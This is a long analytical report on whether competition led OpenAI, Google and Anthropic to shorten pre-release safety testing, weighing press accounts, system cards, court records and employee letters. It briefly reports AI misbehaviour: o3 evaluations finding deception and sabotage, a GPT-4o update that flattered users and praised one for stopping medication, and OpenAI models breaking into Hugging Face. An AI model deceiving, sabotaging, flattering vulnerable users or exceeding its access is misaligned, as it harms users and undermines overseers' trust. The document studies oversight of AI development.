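On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Post had fewer sources for its GPT-4o report. One of the eight was still testing OpenAI's models and called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," the tester said.

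GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers had only days for o3, the model OpenAI was about to release. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* repeated both figures, but they may not measure the same thing. The six months apparently cover GPT-4's whole testing period, while the "days" are what particular testers had. If an outside group had three days' access, OpenAI may still have spent longer testing the model.

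If the accounts of GPT-4o are right, the time allowed for safety work had already fallen from months to days by May 2024. The 2025 report adds that OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept its promise to allow more time, or at least that eight people close to the process hadn't noticed it doing so.

Two of the complaints are about method, and those are easier to check than hours.

A model that refuses to discuss biological weapons may still contain a lot of information about them. Testers can check by fine-tuning a copy of the model so that it doesn't refuse. OpenAI had committed to such tests but, according to the Financial Times, had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder found that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, included a result for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o but none for newer models.

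The GPT-4o card supports part of this. It describes a "research-only" version of GPT-4o that OpenAI specially trained to answer dangerous biological questions and then gave to both experts and novices. On this measure, GPT-4o, which was criticized for its single week of testing, had a more demanding test than some of its successors. That is a reason to be wary of judging a test by its length. OpenAI replied that nobody has set a standard requiring such fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. It may have dropped the tests to save time, or because it thought other tests were sufficient.

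Some testers had worked on "checkpoints", versions of a model saved before it was complete. A former technical employee called it bad practice to release a model different from the one people had tested. OpenAI acknowledged that testers had used checkpoints but said these were nearly identical to the final models. It had already disclosed the practice in its *o3-mini system card*, which lists a "near-final" checkpoint among the versions tested and warns that exact performance may vary. Outsiders can't judge whether testing a near-final version is good enough because they can't see what changed afterwards.

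Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed to automation, which can make a test faster without making it worse. This is a reasonable answer for tests a computer can score, but automation helps less when a biologist has to experiment with the model. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred the newsletter to the updated Preparedness Framework, which describes what OpenAI intends to do.

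A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed". This person could never really tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept its promises. That could explain why many insiders say testing felt rushed but few can name a test that was skipped.

According to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*, OpenAI's advisers decided after the report that o3 didn't reach the "high" level in any category, although the assessments, however short, had found instances of deception and sabotage. METR cautioned that testing before release isn't enough by itself to manage the risk, so longer testing wouldn't be enough either.

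An update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 illustrates METR's point. The new version flattered its users. When one said they had stopped taking medication, it replied, "I'm proud of you". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* connected the failure to cuts in OpenAI's safety staff over the previous year. But OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* said that the safety tests able to block a launch had mostly looked for direct harms by malicious users. Flattering a vulnerable person isn't that kind of harm, so those tests might have missed it even with twice as much time.

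### Accounts from 2026 and from other companies

The closest thing to a comparable allegation in 2026 came from outsiders. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) cited safety experts who said the models might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause development. The experts had no inside knowledge, but they needed little to compare a published policy with a disclosed event. OpenAI did pause some training that summer. It may have paused later than its policy required, but that would be a different failing from shortening safety tests.

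Anthropic's April freeze is more relevant because the company admitted that its vetting of training environments had fallen behind. But the company didn't connect the lapse to a launch date, so the admission doesn't show that a deadline caused it.

Andrew Strait, a former ethics and policy researcher at Google DeepMind, commented on the GPT-4o affair in the Sun Journal. He said outsiders have "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully follow their internal policies. He was making a point about self-regulation and didn't describe a test of a Google model. OpenAI's prominence is not evidence that Google or xAI tests more carefully. Outsiders can compare a company's testing with its promises only if the company made promises and someone disclosed how the testing was done, and both happened unusually often at OpenAI.

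### The cases side by side

Seven of the eight cases in the table concern OpenAI or its models, including Microsoft's test in India. Both GPT-4o cases, the o1 case and the Financial Times report rely only on anonymous sources. Kokotajlo commented by name on the last of these, but he had left OpenAI a year earlier.

Those four are also the only cases in which anyone says that testing suffered because a launch was hurried. The named witnesses talk about approvals in 2022 and 2023, and none describes a deadline. So the most direct evidence for the third claim comes from anonymous sources. This matters less for GPT-4o, because a named spokesperson and a defender of the process both conceded part of what the anonymous sources said.

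| Allegation | Sources | Documents | Company reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022:** Microsoft tested it without the safety board's approval | Kokotajlo, second-hand; McCauley and Hilton, by name | A user's post, which doesn't identify the model | Microsoft denied using GPT-4, then reportedly confirmed it | Use of GPT-4 reportedly conceded; missing approval unresolved |
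| **GPT-4 features, December 2022:** Altman told the board they had approval that they lacked | Toner, by name | The approval records she asked for | None on this point | Unresolved |
| **GPT-4 Turbo, 2023:** Altman wrongly said it could skip the safety board | Murati, under oath | Kwon's Slack message | "Not a big deal" | False statement well supported; skipped review not shown |
| **GPT-4o, May 2024:** OpenAI squeezed final tests into about a week | Three anonymous people, an anonymous preparedness team member and later anonymous sources | System card, with no dates for the final tests | No corners cut, but stressful; more time in future | Squeeze conceded; harm to the testing disputed |
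| **GPT-4o, after launch:** a researcher found that persuasion risk might be "high" | One anonymous source for the detail | System card, which gives "medium" | The later tests had a methodological flaw | Higher score conceded; its validity disputed |
| **o1, September 2024:** Altman pushed for release over staff objections, with post-training unfinished | Mostly one anonymous source | None | Two board members called the evaluations rigorous | Disputed |
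| **o3 and related models, April 2025:** testers had days, and OpenAI left out some fine-tuned tests | Eight anonymous people | o3-mini system card, which confirms tests on a near-final version | Automation saves time; checkpoints nearly identical | Use of checkpoints conceded; thoroughness disputed |
| **Anthropic's training environments, 2026:** production outran vetting | The company itself | Its published account | Froze changes for about a month | Conceded; no launch date involved |

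## Did rivals set the dates? Leaked memos and court records

The reason OpenAI wouldn't move GPT-4o's launch date is still uncertain. The usual explanation, that Google's developer conference began the next day, comes from anonymous sources.

Internal memos, emails and texts can be better evidence. If an executive names a rival's product in a message and then moves a date, that directly supports the claim that rivals set the dates. A message telling staff to work harder because a rival is close shows only that the executive feels the rivalry or wants staff to feel it. Executives use rivals to motivate people, so even a private memo may exaggerate the threat.

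### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google was reassigning teams to build and release AI products before a conference it expected to hold in May, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. In January, in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, the Times described a slide presentation of Google's plans to unveil more than 20 products that year.

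The New York Times attributed the code red to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. He later said he hadn't used the phrase, though he didn't deny that someone had (Fortune, 2023). The reassigned teams and the slides are better evidence than the phrase because they tie a rival's product to a change of plan. But Google holds its May conference every year, so ChatGPT seems to have changed what Google would show there rather than the date.

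The accounts of Bard, the chatbot that Google opened to the public in March 2023, go further. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former workers and reviewed internal documents for an investigation that appears in Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). It gives this sequence:

1. **December 2022:** After the code red, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for Google's AI principles that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Products would still need a perfect score on child safety. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough.
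2. **February 2023:** An employee wrote on an internal message group that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note.
3. **March 2023:** Members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled it, according to people familiar with the matter, and Google launched Bard shortly afterwards as an "experiment".

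Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Some employees also thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Even on Gennai's account, executives went ahead with the launch after reviewers had finished their evaluation and raised risks. Nobody seems to have shortened a test. Still, of the cases on record, this one comes closest to showing every step from a rival's launch to a weaker safety check. It happened at Google, three years before most of the current argument about OpenAI and Anthropic.

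The dangers also differed from those that later testers looked for. One employee found that Bard's advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, which is alarming but very different from helping someone build a biological weapon. Bloomberg didn't report when Google had originally planned to release Bard, so we know that Google sped up but not by how much.

Customers can also pass on pressure from a rival. In April 2023 the public learned that Google employees were shocked that Samsung was considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the default search engine on its phones, which put a contract worth $3 billion a year at risk. A manager who rushed out a product to keep Samsung could truthfully say that a customer had set the date, although Samsung was considering the switch only because Microsoft had put OpenAI's technology into Bing.

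### Sergey Brin's memo on working hours

In late February 2025 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, wrote to employees working on Gemini, the company's main family of AI models. According to The New York Times, he recommended coming into the office at least every weekday and thought 60 hours a week was about the most productive amount to work. He told them that competition had accelerated enormously and that the final race to AGI was under way.

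Brin's memo is one of the plainest statements of race pressure, and he had a lot of influence over the people reading it. But he didn't mention a launch in the passages the newspaper published. Longer hours might have given testers more time before a fixed date. The memo is strong evidence that Google's leaders felt rivalry, but it provides almost no evidence that a rival set a date.

### Altman's "code red" and the date of GPT-5.2

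On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a code red memo of his own. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. The news site The Information, which broke the story that night, reported that he also told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents.

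Google had released its Gemini 3 model two weeks earlier, to wide praise. OpenAI's code red was supposed to last eight weeks and "fend off a resurgent Google", according to the headline of *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025).

The memo is good evidence that a rival changed OpenAI's priorities. Altman put off advertising, so he was probably more worried about losing users than about the next quarter's revenue. The memo is weaker evidence of an emergency, because Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that OpenAI had declared code reds before, whenever its leaders wanted a "focusing effort on one particular topic" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025)).

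OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo, on 11 December. At least three things could explain that date.

**Google's launch.** The Verge's sources said that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but was now aiming for the 9th because of pressure from competitors. The report, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, is the most direct kind of evidence for the second claim, but its sources are anonymous and nobody has published the schedule. The change would be consistent with Altman's public statement in January 2025 that OpenAI would move up some releases because of DeepSeek.

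Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told reporters that the release wasn't a direct result of the code red. According to Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, the model had been in the works for some time and testers had had it for weeks. Simo must be right that nobody built GPT-5.2 in ten days, but her denial doesn't rule out that Gemini 3 had led OpenAI to bring the release forward before Altman wrote his memo.

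In *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, Keegan thought Altman feared that if ChatGPT fell out of favour, OpenAI couldn't generate the cash for the $1.4 trillion of deals it had signed. On this explanation, Google matters because it threatens OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI would have hurried just as much if it had been short of subscribers for any other reason.

On the day of the memo, Altman told colleagues that a new reasoning model was "ahead" of Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own evaluations, The Information reported. Chen wanted to release a version of another model, codenamed Garlic, as soon as possible. BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* noted that GPT-5.2 might not be Garlic. Either way, a company that has just finished a better model has a reason to release it, whatever its rivals are doing.

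OpenAI must have had internal documents that would help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Document that would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's launch | A release calendar from before Gemini 3 with a later date, and the message that changed it | The same calendar already showing 11 December |
| Money | A forecast or board paper that relied on GPT-5.2 by a certain date | Finance staff learning of the date only after others had set it |
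| A better model | Test and approval records showing that the model became ready just before launch | Records showing that it was ready weeks earlier, or still wasn't |

The calendar would be the most useful because it could rule out the rival explanation. If the date did move, the reason would probably be in the message that changed it. The approval records would also show whether testers lost any time.

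All three explanations could be partly true. The state of the model determines the earliest possible release date, while rivals and money affect whether a company releases it then or waits. To measure race pressure, we'd want to know how much longer OpenAI would have waited if Google had released nothing, and we might not be able to learn that even from a complete set of documents.

*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo* reports that some employees asked the company to delay the model's release so that it would have more time to improve it. If so, leaders chose speed over objections from their own staff. But "improve" could as easily mean better spreadsheets as better safeguards, so GPT-5.2 shouldn't be counted as a case of shortened safety work without evidence that the employees meant safeguards.

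### *Musk v. Altman*

A court can force companies to hand over documents that nobody would leak. In January 2026 the court hearing Elon Musk's case against OpenAI unsealed thousands of pages, including partial depositions of Altman, Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Heath (2026) selected the highlights in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*.

#### What each side wanted from the evidence

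Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages. He also asked the court to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and to remove Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, Bloomberg Government reported. So his lawyers looked for evidence of greed and broken promises. In their closing argument, they accused the two men of enriching themselves while failing to open-source OpenAI's technology or prioritise safety, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

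OpenAI wanted the jury to see Musk as a competitor with a grudge. It also published longer extracts from Brockman's private notes to show what it thought Musk's filing had left out.

Neither side needed to prove that a rival had set a launch date. Competition with Google, if anything, helped OpenAI's case, because it explained why a nonprofit would want a for-profit arm and billions of dollars from investors. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also discouraged the lawyers from going further, telling them, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to SecurityWeek. The lawyers were unlikely to look for release calendars and show them to the jury, so we can't conclude much from their absence.

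The verdict doesn't help establish whether rivals set the dates, either. The nine-member advisory jury decided on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Michigan Public (2026) observed that this avoided the case's central questions. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge told him that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, according to Fortune (2026).

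A year earlier, in April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to accept a brief, with help from the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). They wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to keep control of the company. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Steven Adler, so anyone adding up witnesses should be careful not to count them twice. The dispute was about who controls OpenAI, and their brief isn't evidence that a rival changed the date of any particular launch.

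#### Safety reviews

Several witnesses discussed releases but focused mostly on whether Altman had been honest. Tasha McCauley, a former board member, agreed under questioning that six matters had led the board to fire him in 2023. Three involved safety reviews: the unapproved GPT-4 features, the test in India and the false statement about GPT-4 Turbo. A fourth was that he hadn't told the board before releasing ChatGPT. Rivals didn't come up in this exchange.

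Sutskever's deposition weakens one of these allegations. In 2023 he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying, including to Murati about the review of GPT-4 Turbo. Questioned under oath in October 2025, he said the screenshots in the section on that review had all come from Murati. He hadn't spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion was in dispute, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records him saying that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

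Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended at trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo asked an expert on nonprofits what would follow if that were true. The expert thought a board couldn't accept such conduct, but he was answering a hypothetical and wasn't there to establish the facts. Whether the review took place is still unresolved.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, slightly strengthened the evidence about India by testifying that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 there before the joint safety board evaluated it. She didn't think the model was very risky, but she wanted OpenAI to "set strong precedents" for more powerful ones, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Her testimony isn't evidence that a rival was the reason for the early deployment.

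In a 2022 memo criticising Altman's leadership, Murati complained of "constant panic around our projects" and wrote that "our approach is do-everything and do it fast", as quoted in Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026). In her deposition she described her criticism as "completely management related". Some of the schedule pressure at OpenAI may have come from the way Altman ran the company, and might have existed even without competitors.

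#### Google, Microsoft and the need for money

OpenAI's founders worried about Google before OpenAI existed. In a May 2015 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In December 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was "moving very fast", and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because there was less urgency. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes these and many similar messages. By October 2020 Altman was telling Musk that OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get them.

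These messages show why OpenAI needed Microsoft, though none of them set a release date. Microsoft did press for products. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion. OpenAI then expanded the team that took products to market. After ChatGPT came out, Nadella urged Altman to release a paid version and kept checking on progress. This is one side's account, written to make OpenAI look greedy, but the revenue condition should be easy to confirm from the contracts or Microsoft's emails.

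If the filing is right, an employee told to launch by a certain month to meet the $100 million target would have blamed the deadline on an investor. But OpenAI wanted the investor's money largely to keep up with Google. Nadella also testified that he was always dissatisfied with Microsoft's rate of progress, partly "vis-à-vis competition". Rivalry can influence a launch date through a contract, and the people working to that date may never hear a competitor mentioned.

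#### The email about Stability

The document that best fits the second claim is about a much smaller rival, Stability AI, a startup that let anyone download its models. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT, Altman emailed OpenAI's board about releasing a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it "soon, before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out through the lawsuit, and Willison (2026) quoted it that July.

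Altman named Stability as a competitor, tied the timing to it and gave his reasons in writing to the board responsible for overseeing him. He had no obvious motive to invent the threat, since he didn't need to persuade the board to work longer hours.

Texts from the same year show that his colleagues disagreed about this kind of hurry. Sutskever, who later led OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, worried that the company was treating open source as a "side show" and not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Murati was keen to get the technology to developers, but she objected to doing everything to release something "in a couple of weeks at any cost" because they had heard that Stability was about to open-source a similar model. She wrote that this was "not in line at all with my motivations". Heath doesn't give an exact date for the exchange, so it may not be about the model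 in Altman's email, but it does show Murati resisting a release date that she believed a rival had prompted.

Altman's email was only a proposal. OpenAI didn't release an open language model until August 2025, nearly three years later. Stability influenced the date Altman wanted, but something else, perhaps Murati's objections or the sudden success of ChatGPT, had more effect on what OpenAI did.

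## Who speaks and who stays silent

Murati's objection to rushing out a model in response to Stability became public only because Musk sued OpenAI. Most people at frontier developers will never have their messages examined in a lawsuit, so the public hears from them only if they decide to speak. Those who speak may differ from those who don't (a selection effect). Contracts and career worries keep some critics quiet, while reporters and open letters make others easier to hear, so it isn't obvious whether the public record overstates or understates the worry inside these companies.

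Whether the people who speak out are typical employees matters more for some claims than for others. If a tester can prove that a test took five days, it makes no difference whether the tester is typical. But "AI researchers think their companies are moving too fast" is a claim about thousands of people, and the public has heard from a small fraction of them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement. According to the extract in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreement barred them from criticising the company for life, and even acknowledging that it existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Whistleblower Network News noted that these could be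 worth millions of dollars.

OpenAI discouraged departing employees from consulting a lawyer and gave at least one of them seven days to sign, although the original contract allowed 60. When people objected to losing their shares, the company also threatened to exclude them from future tender offers, the occasional events in which staff of a private company can sell their shares.

The secrecy of the agreements damaged the evidence as much as their ban on criticism did. If readers had known about the agreements, they could have discounted a former employee's silence. Because nobody could mention the agreements, readers couldn't tell former employees who had signed away the right to complain from those who had no complaints. This lasted until Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign.

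OpenAI said its executives had noticed the problem in February 2024, but Piper found similar language in exit documents from 29 April. On 23 May, the company said it had never taken away anyone's vested equity and would release former employees from the agreements "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Quartz reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company released a majority of past employees.

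In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the departing employee. Getting that promise takes bargaining power, so the people still bound were probably senior, and senior people are the most likely to know why a launch date moved. The release may therefore not have covered many of the witnesses best placed to say whether pressure from rivals determined launch dates.

OpenAI's release of former employees from their non-disparagement agreements may have made it much easier for some of them to speak. *A Right to Warn* appeared twelve days later. But Jan Leike had criticised OpenAI before the release, so the agreements can't have silenced everyone.

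### The complaint to the securities regulator

OpenAI's critics alleged that its contracts discouraged people both from criticising the company in public and from talking to the authorities. On 1 July 2024, a letter on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to investigate. According to Newsday, the letter referred to a formal complaint the whistleblowers had recently filed and asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that deter people from raising concerns with regulators.

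OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC didn't comment, and it doesn't usually say whether it has opened an investigation. The complaint is good evidence that someone inside the company felt silenced, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the rules.

Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) sent Sam Altman three questions, including how many requests OpenAI had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had let them. A full answer would count at least some of the employees who stayed silent, though it would miss anyone too nervous to ask.

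### Other reasons to keep quiet

Confidentiality agreements are still standard and can deter employees even from conversations their employer has approved. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on letting outsiders check whether companies keep their safety promises, warns that employees may worry that talking to those outsiders would breach their contracts.

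The same paper describes a subtler reason for staying silent. Launches and a rising company valuation reward all staff together, so an employee who criticises a launch puts colleagues' money at risk as well as their own. This pressure has probably grown, because both OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public.

Some researchers also depend on their employer for the right to live in the United States. A worker on an H-1B visa who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. It's hard to know how many people this silences, because they are unlikely to say so. Christian Ryan of Anthropic did sign the July 2026 letter by name, and began a public comment with "As a foreign national". But Anthropic's chief executive had signed the same letter, so Ryan wasn't taking the risk that a lone critic would.

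The small job market also gives employees a reason to stay silent. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and someone who wants to keep doing that work can't risk alienating many of them.

### Why critics are easier to hear

The people who speak come disproportionately from safety teams. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner holds 300 or 400 people, and LinkedIn listed about 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that summer, so safety staff may be between 1% and 2% of them. Yet of the ten best-known employees who left between May 2024 and September 2026, from Leike to Jacob Coxon, six had worked on safety or on preparing for advanced AI.

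There are innocent reasons why so many witnesses come from safety teams. People who worry about AI apply for safety jobs, and once there they see more of the testing. Reporters also value their opinions about safety more than an accountant's. But this means that the witnesses don't represent employees as a whole.

Reporters look for critics too, and a few sources can stand in for a large group. Mills's report drew on more than two dozen sources, and its headline described "employees" of Anthropic and OpenAI as fearing that their unreleased models were too unsafe to release. That is a lot of sources for a news story, but the two companies had about 16,000 employees on LinkedIn, and 25 people would be under 0.2% of them even if every source worked there. The sources may have accurately described what many colleagues think, but that would be second-hand evidence of the colleagues' views.

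Complaints can also become exaggerated as people repeat them. In the letter to Altman, Grassley wrote that the Washington Post had quoted multiple employees "admitting" that OpenAI "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols for GPT-4o. But the preparedness team member who used the word "skirted" was denying that OpenAI had done so.

This kind of selection affects even claims about particular events. Insiders told reporters about the testing of GPT-4o and o1, but people rarely contact reporters when a test runs on schedule. The launches we know about are probably worse than average, and we can't tell by how much.

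### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyal people tend to try complaining for longer. Coxon did both. His name is on the *Pacing the Frontier* list of 28 July 2026, and he resigned six weeks later.

Most public testimony comes from people who were worried and left. People who left contented are heard from much less. Someone who leaves for a better-paid job, or because they are tired, has no reason to write a thread about safety, and few journalists would cover it if they did. Calvin French-Owen's memoir of OpenAI attracted attention partly because there was so little like it.

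Worried employees who stay have more to say than contented leavers, but they are hard to hear from because they have a salary and unvested shares to lose, and some believe they can do more good by arguing inside. A few, such as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks at Anthropic, speak under their own names, while others appear only as unnamed sources.

Silence from employees who were content when they left makes departures look more like protests than they were, while silence from worried employees who stayed makes the remaining workforce look calmer than it is. These errors push in opposite directions, but there's no reason to expect them to cancel out.

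Hirschman also noticed that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives an organisation of the critics it most needs. OpenAI may be an example, since by Kokotajlo's count it lost nearly half its AGI safety staff in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Departures like these move critics outside the company, so silence among the remaining staff may only mean that the people who objected have left.

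### Why a count of critics can't measure the worry

Suppose a company has N employees. Let π be the share of them who hold some worry, for instance that competition is making the company reckless. Let a be the chance that a person with the worry says so in public. Let b be the chance that someone without it says the same thing anyway, perhaps because of a grudge or because friends are signing a letter. Then:

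**expected speakers = N[πa + (1 − π)b]**

The first term covers the worried employees who speak, and the second covers everyone else who does. Here are four versions of a company with 5,000 employees:

| Share who hold the worry (π) | Chance that a worried person speaks (a) | Chance that anyone else says the same (b) | Expected speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0 | 5 |
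| 100% | 0.1% | 0 | 5 |
| 0% | Any | 0.1% | 5 |

In the top row, 500 people are worried and one in a hundred of them speaks out. In the second row, 2,500 are worried and one in five hundred speaks out. An outsider who sees five critics can't tell which row describes the company. The bottom row is far-fetched, since it requires every critic to be insincere or mistaken, but the count alone doesn't rule it out.

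We can't work out π without knowing a, which changes over time and depends on contracts, visas, share prices and how the last critic was treated. If the end of OpenAI's exit agreements made worried people five times as likely to speak, the number of critics would rise fivefold even if no one became more worried. The growth in public criticism since 2024 is therefore weak evidence that conditions inside the companies have got worse.

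The employees who speak out can be unrepresentative of the company. Suppose 100 of a lab's 5,000 employees work on safety, 80% of them are worried, and 5% of the worried ones speak out, which makes four critics. If 10% of the other 4,900 are worried and 0.2% of those speak out, that adds about one more. Four of the five critics then come from a team that makes up 2% of the company, and about 11% of all employees are worried.

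Now suppose that half of the other 4,900 are worried, but only 0.04% of the worried ones speak. The public would still hear from four safety researchers and one other person, even though just over half the staff are worried. The sceptics are right that the people who speak are an unusual minority, but this doesn't show that the silent majority disagrees.

### What the July 2026 signatures show

*Pacing the Frontier* looks like a better measure because so many more people took part. On the evening of its first day, Andrew Trask, who runs the AI nonprofit OpenMined, compared the number of signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the figures, which give a floor and a ceiling for how many employees agreed with the letter:

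| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Lowest possible share who agreed | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 100% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 100% |

These are worst-case bounds, which statisticians get by assuming nothing about the people they haven't heard from. If s is the share who signed and q is the share of non-signers who agree with the letter, the total share who agree is s + (1 − s)q. This ranges from s, if no non-signers agree, to 100%, if they all do. Non-signers may have disagreed, been on holiday, distrusted petitions or never seen the letter, so q could be almost anything.

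The bounds don't even show which company had the highest share of employees who agreed with the letter. If 10% of non-signers at Anthropic and 20% at Google agreed with it, total agreement would be about 19% at Anthropic and 22% at Google, although the share of employees who signed was five times as high at Anthropic.

The signatures still set a useful minimum for how many employees are concerned about the pace of AI. Hundreds of current employees at each of two companies signed the letter, so the concern isn't confined to a few people who have quit. But the minimum covers only what the letter says, and the letter doesn't mention shortened safety tests, so the signatures don't show that any signer believes tests were shortened.

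#### How good are the numbers?

Trask counted signatures by searching the letter's web page for each company's name, which can count a person twice if their entry repeats the name, as in "Research Engineer, Google DeepMind, Google". A plain-text copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the same day has slightly lower totals of 533 for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI and 191 for Google, though some of the difference may be late signatures. The lower totals hardly change the shares, which become 9.6%, 3.2% and 1.9%.

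The LinkedIn figures are a bigger problem because they rely on what people put on their own profiles. They can include contractors and people who have left, and they miss anyone without a profile. French-Owen put OpenAI's staff at about 3,000 in mid-2025, so either the company more than tripled in a year or LinkedIn's 10,473 is too high. If OpenAI had 6,000 employees, nearly 6% of them had signed.

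Google's share is the least reliable. The list groups signers under Google as a whole and includes a security executive at Google Cloud. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so Trask's headcount of 10,219 must cover only part of the company, apparently DeepMind. The signers would make up under 0.2% of all Google employees. Calculating the share for DeepMind alone would require knowing which signers work there.

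Some of the letter's signers at the other companies are not researchers either. Anthropic's signers include a recruiter and an account executive who sells to the public sector. Their concern counts, but they are unlikely to know much about how the company tests a model.

#### Permission to sign

The table may be closer to a ranking of how safe each company's staff felt signing than of how worried they were. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees take little risk when they sign a text that their employer helped write.

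Meta's 62 signers took a public position closer to a competitor's than to that of their own chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who attacked rival labs' talk of doom the same day. A signature from Meta is therefore probably better evidence of strong feeling than one from Anthropic.

Some of the gap between companies may reflect real differences between them. Anthropic has always presented itself as the cautious developer, and people who worry about AI tend to go to work there, as Leike did.

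Despite official approval, nearly a quarter of the people on the first day's list (267 of 1,134) signed anonymously. They may have been worried about strangers online or a future employer rather than their current one.

The letter probably over-represents senior people as well. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had focused on them, and that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed. Marks offered a different explanation that September, writing of AI companies that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reported. If he's right, the signatures understate concern less among decision-makers than among everyone else. But he was only giving his impression of his colleagues.

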